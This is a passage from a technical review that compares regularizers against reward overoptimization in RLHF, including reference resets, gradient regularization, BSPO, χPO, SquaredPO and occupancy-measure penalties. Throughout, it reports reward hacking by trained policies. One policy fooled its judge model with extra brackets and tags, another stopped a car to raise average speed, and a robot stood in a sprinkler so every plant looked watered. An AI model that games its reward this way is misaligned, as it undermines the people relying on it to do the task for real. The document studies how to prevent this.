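*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training can raise the curve without a new divergence. It used the same kind of synthetic design for Reddit summaries. The gold model was Skywork-Reward, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, which labeled about 278,000 pairs to train the proxies.

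Their baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the average, combined with an ordinary reverse KL penalty. The alternative was a reference reset, in which they replaced the reference policy with the current policy after every 200 gradient steps and continued training against the same reward model. The penalty was still reverse KL, but it measured distance from a more recent model.

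If every stage reached its exact optimum, resets would change only the effective β, so the resulting policies would lie on the same reward–drift curve as ordinary reverse KL. Each stage multiplies the previous stage's probabilities by exp(r/β), apart from normalization. After k stages, the original reference probabilities have been multiplied by exp(kr/β), the same factor that a single stage with penalty strength β/k would give.

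Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL from the initial model for Pythia 1B. Resetting the reference model gave a higher curve than keeping it fixed with any β they tried. They searched six values from 0.03 to 0.08 for the fixed reference and five from 0.2 to 0.4 for resets, which need a larger β because the KL from each stage adds up.

Resets also did better at equal proxy reward. By the calculation above, five stages at β = 0.3 should match one long stage at β = 0.06. Around the point in training where Ackermann and colleagues expected a match, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Because resets did better at both equal KL and equal proxy reward, their advantage is harder to attribute to the choice of measure.

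The gold model also compared each model's summaries with reference summaries. TR-DPO in the table is DPO with reference resets.

| Win rate (%) | Before preference training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
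| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Three of the four models gained 8 to 16 points from resets under GRPO. The exception, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, already scored 82.5% without resets and did half a point worse with them. With DPO, resets changed win rates by less than 2 points. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors a better training path could avoid.

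Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets work only because they weaken the penalty as training goes on. They kept the original reference policy and lowered β to β/i in stage i, which has the same exact optimum as resets. This schedule clearly beat a constant β but didn't match resets. A baseline with a constant β therefore understates what a KL penalty to a fixed reference can do, and part of the advantage in the table might disappear against a baseline that uses this schedule.

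The comparison has other weaknesses. Ackermann and colleagues chose the learning rate on a different model and dataset, and it may not suit every method here equally well. They also tried several reset intervals on Pythia 1B, an extra setting that the fixed-reference baseline doesn't have. Longer intervals gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward but took more compute. The win rates have no error bars, and with resets the larger Pythia model finished slightly below the smaller one. Differences of a few points may therefore not mean much, though a 16-point difference is harder to explain this way.

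If the main result holds up, the stopping-point claim is false as a general rule, because runs with the same reward model, the same kind of penalty and the same distance from the initial model can reach different gold rewards. This is no evidence for χ², since both sides of the comparison use reverse KL. It also raises the standard for a rival divergence, because a χ² method that beats KL with a fixed reference might still lose to KL with a moving one.

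*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes a related method, DAR, which moves the reference only part of the way toward the current policy by penalizing distance from a blend of the initial and current policies. In sweeps of β on three datasets, DAR reached higher rewards with less KL than the other online methods. However, the plots measure DAR's KL from the same blend. A policy is usually closer to its own recent version than to its starting point, so the plotted KL is probably smaller than DAR's KL from the initial model. The comparison therefore doesn't match the methods on KL from the initial model.

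Neither method collects new preference data. Gao and colleagues considered a procedure that does, in which developers train a new reward model in each of k rounds, using fresh labels for the current policy's responses. If a and b stay the same and distances add up across rounds, their formula gives an extra gold reward of b·d·log k. Taken literally, the formula implies that two rounds would double the height of the peak. They expected it to fail for large k and didn't test it. Resets use no new labels, so this calculation can't explain their success.

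### Flat regions and gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues explain the effect of resets by the shape of the proxy reward. They argue that policies often exploit narrow peaks, where a small change in a response greatly changes its score. If true quality varies more gradually between similar responses, a narrow peak is probably an error in the proxy. Training that settles in flatter regions should then find fewer of these errors.

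They tracked a Pythia 1B model to test this. After each reset, the gradient (how steeply the proxy reward changes with the model's weights) briefly became large as the reward rose, then shrank once the reward leveled off. Random changes to the weights then lowered the proxy reward less, and the proxy agreed better with the gold model about the policy's own responses. On this account, a reset helps because it lets the policy start the next stage from a region where the reward model is more accurate.

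The evidence for the mechanism is a correlation within training runs. The accompanying proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the proxy reward could be wrong even where it is flat, in which case seeking flatness might encourage overoptimization.

The explanation suggests penalizing the gradient directly. Gradient regularization maximizes

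E[r] − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ is the strength of the regularization. At each step, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two shows how to move towards flatter regions. The method has no reference policy and no divergence.

Ackermann and colleagues compared it with KL on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They chose each regularizer's strength by grid search and stopped each run early. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the preference pairs and later compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

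| Win rate (%), Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Here a KL penalty beat no regularization at every size, even though all methods could stop early. The comparison doesn't plot gold reward against drift, so it can't show whether the KL runs followed a different curve from the unpenalized runs. But if the penalty had only stopped training early, it shouldn't have produced a better best checkpoint. This is hard to reconcile with the null result of Gao and colleagues. Hyperparameters, which they warned about, may partly explain the difference.

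Resets lost their advantage on this dataset, where they were slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty at the smallest model size and worse at the other two. Gradient regularization came first at every size, but its largest lead, 59.2% against 52.8%, was at 3 billion parameters, where the search was most limited. Ackermann and colleagues tried only two values of β for KL at that size, 0.05 and 0.1, and list a single value of γ. The better of two values is always at the edge of the range, so a third might have done better. They tuned the KL baseline more thoroughly for the smaller models, trying five values of β, and gradient regularization led by only 1.6 points there.

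They also repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each time with a new starting policy and a new reward model.

| Win rate (%), Qwen 2.5 1.5B | First run | Second run | Third run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1 | 27.6 | 38.5 | 30.4 |
| Reference resets | 22.3 | 27.1 | 42.4 | 30.6 |
| Gradient regularization | 28.3 | 29.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 2.2 points on average. Resets did best in the third run, which had the strongest reward model. The starting policy and reward model made a far bigger difference, since the KL penalty's win rate varied by 13 points across the runs. Someone who compares two penalties using only one trained reward model could easily mistake luck for an effect of the penalty.

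Another experiment is less favorable to gradient regularization. When Ackermann and colleagues tested design choices on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, gradient regularization scored at most 58.4% across four values of γ. On the same model and task, the tuned KL penalty had a win rate of 62.2% and resets had 78.1%. The comparison isn't fair, because the design tests used one random seed and may not have trained for as long, but it gives no evidence that gradient regularization would have performed best on this task.

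The largest relative gains come from a test in which Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school math problems, with a small language model as judge. Without regularization, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and tags, and it solved only 20.7% of the test problems. A KL penalty raised this to 24.2%, and gradient regularization raised it to 41.0%. They carried β over from the earlier experiments, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-tuned KL penalty could achieve.

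### Penalizing text outside the reward data

Another way to raise the curve is to identify where the reward model lacks data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a gold model on Llama 3 8B and used it to label 30,000 pairs. They then trained proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and optimized a 7-billion-parameter policy against them.

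BSPO gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. If the policy picks a token that is unsupported according to this output, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value. The method is designed to leave the values of supported tokens unchanged. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so a practical version needs a probability cutoff below which a token counts as unsupported.

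Dai and colleagues first checked whether unsupported tokens predict errors in the proxy reward model. They collected responses from many stages of training and paired them with responses from the initial model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. Unsupported tokens became more frequent during ordinary training and rose sharply when overoptimization set in.

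They then compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths, plotting reward against KL from the initial policy. The runs with KL penalties began to overoptimize at fairly low KL, while BSPO's gold reward kept rising at higher KL. The higher-curve claim predicts this pattern for a better regularizer, and varying the KL coefficient didn't reproduce it.

The result supports one premise of the case for χ², that reward models make more mistakes on responses their data don't cover. But BSPO checks whether the reward model's training data support a token, while χ² compares a whole response's probability with its probability under the reference policy. As noted earlier, these two measures of coverage can disagree when other models wrote the preference data. Even when the reference policy wrote the data, χ² penalizes a harmless but unusual wording that BSPO might allow because each of its tokens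 is ordinary in context. BSPO's success makes it more plausible that a penalty aimed at poorly covered responses can beat reverse KL, but it doesn't show that χ² is precise enough to do so.

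## Head-to-head comparisons of divergences on language models

Changing the divergence in DPO takes about one line of code, because the loss compares the preferred and rejected responses through f′, the slope of the penalty. An experimenter can replace f′ and keep the data, model and optimizer the same, which makes direct methods convenient for testing χ² against reverse KL. The results so far mostly support the tolerance claim. When each method uses its best setting, either the gap between them is small or they also differ in something other than the divergence.

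### The first substitutes for reverse KL

Wang and colleagues introduced this swap in 2023 with a different aim, to preserve diversity, because reverse KL tends to concentrate a policy on a few kinds of answer. They replaced it with forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and a family of α-divergences that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. They concluded that the choice of divergence lets a developer trade reward against diversity, and that their versions of DPO used divergence more efficiently than PPO-based methods. The comparison with PPO changes the training algorithm as well as the penalty, and PPO can increase KL a lot through changes that don't raise the reward.

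Neither finding tests the case for χ², because the derivation excludes plain χ² and the penalties that replaced reverse KL all restrain large ratios less than reverse KL does. The slope for reverse KL, log u + 1, grows without bound as the ratio u increases, while the slope for an α-divergence, (1 − u^(−α))/α, never exceeds 1/α and the slope for Jensen-Shannon never exceeds log 2.

This changes how DPO fits a preference pair. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, even an unlimited rise in the preferred response's probability adds at most 0.2 to its implicit reward. That increase alone gives the rater's choice a predicted probability of only 55%, so DPO can go higher only by lowering the rejected response's probability. If a steep penalty on large ratios is what prevents overoptimization, these substitutes should do worse than reverse KL, as forward KL did in the three-response example.

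### The χPO experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, already trained to write summaries, and used the same learning rate, batch size and optimizer. Each trained model summarized 512 held-out posts, always choosing the most likely next token. GPT-4o compared the results with the dataset's own summaries, in random order.

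The experiment covered two values of β and three training lengths. Huang and colleagues regard β = 0.05 and one epoch (one pass through the data) as standard for DPO. The other settings weaken the penalty or lengthen training, which makes overoptimization more likely. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) | Difference |
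|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 35.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 49.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.1 |

Averaged over all six settings, χPO wins 52.6% of comparisons and DPO wins 27.1%, a gap of 25.5 points. But both methods do best at the standard setting, where the gap is 0.7 points with a standard error of about 2.5. Nearly 90% of the average gap comes from the three settings with β = 0.005. χPO stays above 50% there, but DPO collapses, so anyone tuning DPO would reject that β after a single run.

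The table is therefore good evidence for the tolerance claim but almost none for a higher peak, though three seeds are too few to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. DPO's best result may also be higher than the table shows, because the table reports only final checkpoints. When Huang and colleagues plotted the win rate over two epochs of training at β = 0.05, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO kept improving and leveled off in the second epoch. DPO's peak varied a lot between seeds, however, so a developer might find it hard to stop training there.

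In the same runs, χPO had a much lower KL from the reference policy than DPO. Its lower KL and higher win rate could mean that χPO achieves more reward at the same KL, or that both methods follow the same curve of reward against KL and DPO had gone past the peak. To tell these apart, we would need DPO runs with a stronger penalty, but the experiment has none above β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues also measured KL and win rate on different responses, sampling at temperature 1 for KL and temperature 0 for win rate.

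### A divergence weaker than χ²

Most of the χPO results in the table don't come from the penalty in the χPO theorem. Huang and colleagues found that large probability ratios sometimes made training unstable, so they replaced u + log u in the loss with the more general form

u^α + γ log u.

Setting α and γ to 1 gives the original χPO. A smaller α gives a divergence of order 1 + α, which lies between KL and χ², while γ sets the weight of the KL part. In the family that Wang and colleagues used, raising α instead moves the penalty from reverse KL towards forward KL. At each β, Huang and colleagues searched over α = ¼ and 1 and γ = 0.1 and 1. This gave χPO a larger search than DPO, which has neither parameter.

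The paper's list of final settings gives α as 1.25 or 2.00, although the text limits α to at most 1. These values would make sense if the list shows 1 + α. On that reading, five of the six settings used α = ¼, and only the run with β = 0.05 and two epochs used the original χPO (α = 1). That run's win rate of 56.1% is 5.8 points above DPO's at the same setting, but only 0.3 points above DPO's best.

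The softer penalty grows much more slowly than the χ² penalty. At a ratio of one million, log u is about 14, u^¼ is about 32 and u is a million. For ratios between about 4 and 5,500, u^¼ is smaller than log u. Huang and colleagues say their proof technique also gives a guarantee for these intermediate divergences, with a somewhat slower rate. In practice, their search favored a penalty that is much larger than KL's only at very large ratios, partly because it was easier to optimize.

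### What the same β requires of each loss

The same β has different effects in DPO and χPO. Suppose the rejected response keeps its reference probability. Under DPO, the log ratio of the preferred response must rise by 1/β nats before the model gives it a lead of 1 in implicit reward, which corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. The rise needed under χPO follows from the settings above.

| β | Epochs | Rise needed under χPO (nats) | Rise needed under DPO (nats) |
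|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 9.7 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 11.9 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 1, 2 or 4 | 21 | 200 |

At β = 0.005, the DPO loss strongly pushes the log ratios apart until they differ by hundreds of nats, so DPO's collapse isn't surprising. By this measure, χPO at β = 0.005 corresponds to DPO at β = 0.05. Comparing those two sets of runs gives different results from the table of win rates. DPO leads by 5.2 points after one epoch, but χPO leads by 2.5 points after two epochs and by 13.6 after four.

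After this adjustment, χPO still tolerates long training better, but the gaps at β = 0.005 are no longer enormous. The adjustment is rough because a model can also fit a pair by lowering the probability of the rejected response. With α = ¼, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.005, gaining a lead of 1 this way would require lowering that response's log-probability by about 1,990 nats, compared with 200 under DPO. The χPO loss therefore favors raising the probability of preferred responses over lowering that of rejected ones, which may partly explain why χPO tolerates longer training.

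By the same measure, DPO would need a β of about 0.08 to 0.35 to match the χPO runs at β = 0.05. A sweep that included those values could show whether DPO with a stronger penalty also avoids degrading over four epochs.

### SquaredPO on a larger model

DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair, with the rejected one falling faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) introduces SquaredPO, a method whose penalty is designed to reduce this effect, called probability displacement in the paper. The penalty uses f(u) = ½(log u)², which isn't convex and so doesn't define an f-divergence in the usual sense, but still leads to a DPO-style loss.

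Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on the Reddit preference pairs with SquaredPO, χPO and DPO. All three used β = 0.01 and a standard learning rate for DPO, and trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) rather than the full model. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 validation posts with the starting model's.

| Win rate against the starting model (%) | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
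| 1 epoch | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 epochs | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 epochs | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

The pattern resembles that of the χPO experiment, with DPO slightly ahead at its best epoch and the alternatives declining much less with further training. Scores on general instructions after one epoch are also nearly equal. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a strong baseline's and corrects for length, the win rates were 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions graded from 1 to 10, the scores were 7.92, 7.90 and 7.93, in the same order.

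A model unchanged by training would win half of the comparisons in the table. No method improved on the starting model by as much as 2 points, so there was little improvement for a penalty to preserve. SquaredPO's steady win rate near 51% shows that it avoids damaging the model, but a very small learning rate might do the same.

The shared β again gives DPO a much weaker penalty. At β = 0.01, DPO reaches a lead of 1 when the log ratios are 100 nats apart. SquaredPO reaches it when the log probability of the rejected response falls by only 3.4 nats, and the original χPO reaches it when that of the preferred response rises by 4.6 nats. Pipano and colleagues point out that they didn't tune SquaredPO and that it might do better after one epoch with other settings. By the same reasoning, DPO might do better after four epochs with a larger β.

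SquaredPO also casts doubt on the idea that χPO is robust in these experiments because χ² heavily penalizes large ratios. SquaredPO penalizes them less than reverse KL does. At a ratio of 1,000, f(u) is about 24 for SquaredPO, 6,900 for reverse KL and 499,000 for χ² with the factor of ½. Yet SquaredPO did at least as well as χPO after two and four epochs. In this setting, robustness to long training seems to come from a loss that small changes can satisfy, and doesn't seem to require a steep penalty on responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

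### Unseen responses and displacement

Direct methods may be a poor test of the theory behind χ². Pipano and colleagues prove that, for every f that permits a DPO-style loss, the loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only those in the preference data. The loss therefore does not explicitly penalize moving probability to unseen responses, whichever divergence it comes from. Any restraint on such shifts has to come from how the network generalizes or from an added assumption, such as the limit on implicit rewards in the χPO theorem.

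They also propose a test for whether a penalty encourages displacement, based on the ratio u at which f(u) is lowest. This minimum is at 0.37 for reverse KL, 0.57 for χPO and 1 for SquaredPO. If the penalty excludes unseen responses and one of them has a higher estimated reward than anything in the data, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every response in the data by at most the ratio at the minimum. If that ratio is 1 or above, these probabilities are not forced to fall.

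However, functions with different minima can give the same loss. Replacing u log u with u log u − u + 1 leaves the reverse KL divergence unchanged. It also leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because the constant it adds to the slope cancels between the two responses. But it moves the minimum from 0.37 to 1, so ordinary DPO passes the test. The test therefore can't explain why SquaredPO and DPO behave differently.

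DPO and SquaredPO behave differently in training. Among the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the UltraFeedback dataset, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO. One possible explanation is SquaredPO's steep slope at low ratios, which makes the pressure to raise a preferred response's probability grow quickly as that probability falls.

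### A KL ensemble against χPO

Barla and colleagues kept the reverse KL penalty and made the policy pessimistic in another way. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a DPO-style model on each. To generate text, it gives each next token the lowest probability that any of the models assigns, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one model gives a token 60% and another gives it 10%, the token gets 10% before rescaling. A response therefore becomes unlikely if only one of the models gives it a high probability.

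Several models were trained on UltraFeedback for multiple epochs, with β = 0.1 for every method. On 805 AlpacaEval prompts, Llama 3 70B Instruct judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's. The table reports each method at its best epoch, so a method gains no advantage from declining later in training than the others. The standard errors measure only variation across prompts, because all runs used a single training seed.

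| Win rate at the best epoch (%) | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

PEPO beats χPO by 5.4 points on Llama and 4.4 on Mistral, but it had some advantages in the comparison. Barla and colleagues tried ensembles of two, three and four models for PEPO, and only one set of penalty parameters for χPO. PEPO also uses more compute to generate text, because it runs every member of the ensemble for each token. Still, the result suggests that a developer can improve on χPO without giving up reverse KL.

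χPO also has its best result here, a lead of 10.4 points over DPO with a supervised loss on Mistral. The lead on Llama is only 1 point. The supervised loss makes the comparison hard to interpret, because it trains the policy to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. Barla and colleagues do this to approximate the distribution that produced the data, but it may hold the policy back. The comparison at the best epoch doesn't include plain DPO, which they plot separately. Its win rate rises over the first few epochs and then drops sharply.

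### Preference data from other models

Barla and colleagues attribute part of χPO's deficit to the coverage problem described earlier, since other models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback. They test this explanation in a toy problem with three possible answers, whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The best answer makes up 93% of the data. When the reference policy matches the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the reference policy gives the best answer only 0.025% of the time, PEPO still finds it, but χPO and DPO do not.

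The failure of χPO there depends on β as well as coverage. The policy has to multiply the best answer's probability by almost 4,000 to give that answer nearly all the time. At the β of 0.001 in this test, the χPO penalty limits the ratio to about 500 even if every reward estimate is right, so the best answer appears about 12% of the time. Reducing β to 0.0001 would raise this limit enough, but it would also weaken the protection against errors. A shared β can hurt χPO, just as it hurt DPO in the experiments on summaries.

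### Why early stopping might not be enough

Even if DPO does well at its best epoch, Barla and colleagues argue that a developer can't stop there in practice. Developers can't monitor response quality during training, they say, and the loss on held-out preference pairs is a poor substitute. In their DPO runs, higher held-out losses often went with higher win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse checkpoint.

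This is a good reason not to choose a checkpoint by its loss, but a developer can use a judge model instead, as Barla and colleagues do after every epoch. Generating and judging the 805 answers for their Llama model takes about half an hour, compared with 3.6 hours for one epoch of ordinary training. Judging answers to a separate set of prompts in the same way would find a good DPO checkpoint without using the held-out loss. Barla and colleagues chose each method's best epoch on the same prompts they used to report its score, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

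The judge can also choose the wrong checkpoint, and this matters less for a policy that stays good for several epochs, but that is again an argument about tolerance to when training stops. To show that early stopping can't close the gap, an experiment would need to choose DPO's checkpoint with the judge and still find that the rival scores higher.

### χ² without training

Huang, Block and colleagues avoid training noise by applying the χ² divergence at inference time, using the rejection sampling method described earlier. Results then depend on β and the number of draws, not on the learning rate, the number of epochs or the training seed. They prove that the quality of the accepted response doesn't decline as the number of draws grows, whereas best-of-n can select responses that the reward model overrates when n is large.

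Best-of-n isn't a stand-in for a reverse KL policy, however. It already limits large ratios, because no response can become more than n times as likely as before. In the earlier example with a dull answer, a good answer and a rare exploit, best-of-n picks the exploit whenever it appears among the draws. Its gold reward is therefore

6 · 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ − 5.

The gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 0.78 when n = 27 and falls to −2.8 when n = 1,000. The best gold reward at any β was 0.88 for χ² and 0.27 for reverse KL. Tuned best-of-n is therefore much closer to χ² than to reverse KL, and a χ² method could easily beat best-of-1,000 while barely improving on best-of-27.

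The sampling approach would also allow a controlled comparison of the two divergences. An experimenter could draw one large pool of responses, score it once, and weight the responses by the exponential factor to approximate the reverse KL policy and by the linear factor to approximate the χ² policy. Both policies would then use the same responses and reward errors, and the experimenter could sweep β with almost no extra computation.

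### Self-play

Huang and colleagues also propose a version of χPO for preferences that can be circular. Each round scores responses by their expected win rate against the current policy's responses, and the update penalizes distance from both the reference policy and the current one. They prove a guarantee for this self-play method but test only ordinary χPO on language models, so there is no win rate to compare with a tuned KL baseline. A fair baseline would also need a moving reference, because Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference under reverse KL gave higher reward at the same drift.

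### Gaps at the best settings

The table covers the three experiments that included χPO. Each gap is the first-named method's best win rate minus the other method's best win rate.

| Experiment and model | Methods | Penalties | Drift matched? | Search for the KL method | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Pythia 1B | χPO vs. DPO | Order 1.25 plus reverse KL vs. reverse KL | No | Two β values, three training lengths | 0.7 |
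| Pipano and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | χPO vs. DPO | χ² plus reverse KL vs. reverse KL | No | One β, three checkpoints | −0.6 |
| Pipano and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | SquaredPO vs. DPO | ½(log u)² vs. reverse KL | No | One β, three checkpoints | −0.8 |
| Barla and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | χPO vs. DPO with a supervised loss | χ² plus reverse KL vs. reverse KL | No | One β, best epoch | 1.0 |
| Barla and colleagues, Mistral 7B | χPO vs. DPO with a supervised loss | χ² plus reverse KL vs. reverse KL | No | One β, best epoch | 10.4 |
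| Barla and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | χPO vs. PEPO | χ² plus reverse KL vs. reverse KL with an ensemble | No | One β, three ensemble sizes, best epoch | −5.4 |
| Barla and colleagues, Mistral 7B | χPO vs. PEPO | χ² plus reverse KL vs. reverse KL with an ensemble | No | One β, three ensemble sizes, best epoch | −4.4 |

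## Comparisons in simulated control and planning tasks

In a simulator, the experimenter writes the gold reward into the program, so no judge has to estimate it. Runs also need so little compute that the experimenter can train five copies of a policy at each of a dozen penalty strengths, a far wider search than χPO and DPO received. The largest gains in these experiments usually came from changing what the penalty measures. Replacing KL with χ² gave smaller and less consistent gains.

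### Penalizing situations instead of actions

A control policy takes many actions in a row, and each one affects the situation, or state, that it faces next. Its occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in state s taking action a:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ_t γᵗ · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ],

where the discount factor γ, just below 1, gives later steps less weight. An action penalty compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the states the trained policy visits. An occupancy penalty compares where the two policies spend their time.

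Small differences in actions can add up to large differences in occupancy. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of moving from a safe state to a bad one it can't leave, and the trained policy has a 2% chance. The KL between their actions in the safe state is only 0.004 nats. But with γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no f-divergence penalty on actions can rule out reward hacking. For any such penalty, including χ², they build a task in which some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalized objective but lower on gold reward.

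### The bound behind the χ² penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the gold reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing a policy for such a proxy and getting less gold reward than the reference policy earns. This definition excludes useless proxies, such as the gold reward with its sign reversed, and makes the reference policy's gold reward the threshold for failure.

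To get their bound, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the gold reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². The change-of-measure argument used earlier for χPO limits how much this error can grow under another policy, which gives

gold gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π, μ_ref)) ].

For example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.375 standard deviations. The bound suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

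A positive value of the bound rules out reward hacking, but the bound can't always be made positive. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy has a positive bound. A developer also doesn't know r, because measuring it requires the gold reward.

### Which change helped

They tested the idea in four control tasks:

- **Traffic:** In the traffic simulator described at the start, a policy can raise the proxy, average speed, by stopping an autonomous car on a highway ramp so that highway traffic never has to slow down.
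- **Pandemic:** The policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** The policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The gold reward measures health risk, while the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot on a small grid waters plants. Standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered to it.

In each task, training on the proxy without a penalty left the policy far below the reference policy.

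Occupancy ratios have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Its output estimates the log ratio, which they use to compute a penalty that PPO subtracts from the reward. They clip this penalty because the χ² version exponentiates the estimate and can become unstable. The experiments therefore test a χ² penalty that cannot grow past a limit.

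In each task, the experiments tested seven coefficients for χ², over the range suggested by the theory, and 13 or 14 for KL, over a much wider range. The table shows the median gold reward at the best coefficient, with the standard deviation over five seeds. The occupancy columns use states alone or states with actions, whichever did better.

| Task | Reference policy | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² |
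|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −1.15 ± 0.05 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −10.68 ± 0.15 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | −47.6 ± 0.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 ± 0.11 | 6.24 ± 0.09 | 7.62 ± 0.06 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |

When the penalty applies to actions, replacing KL with χ² makes almost no difference. Applying KL to occupancy instead of actions improves the result in every task, including by 24,500 points in glucose. Then replacing KL with χ² adds 1,300 points in glucose but lowers the result in the pandemic task, where KL on state occupancy did best.

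The tomato task is the strongest case for χ². Once the χ² coefficient was large enough to prevent hacking, even the worst χ² result on state occupancy (7.95) beat the best KL result (7.62). The main results table in *Correlated Proxies* shows a larger gap because it lists KL's 7.07 at a coefficient of 0.8 rather than the 7.62 at 0.08, which appears in the full results. At the next lower coefficient, 0.04, the KL median was 1.17. A finer search between 0.04 and 0.08 might find a better KL result.

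These sweeps give mixed support to the tolerance claim. In the glucose task, with penalties on states and actions together, both divergences beat the reference policy over a fivefold range of coefficients. In the traffic task, KL beat it over about a hundredfold range, except at one coefficient where it did slightly worse. χ² beat it over at least a tenfold range, but the sweep ended there.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient by the gold reward on the same runs they reported. They used the same learning rate for every penalty and didn't compare the methods at equal drift. The table therefore compares each method's best gold reward after a fairly thorough search over the coefficient alone.

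### When no coefficient works

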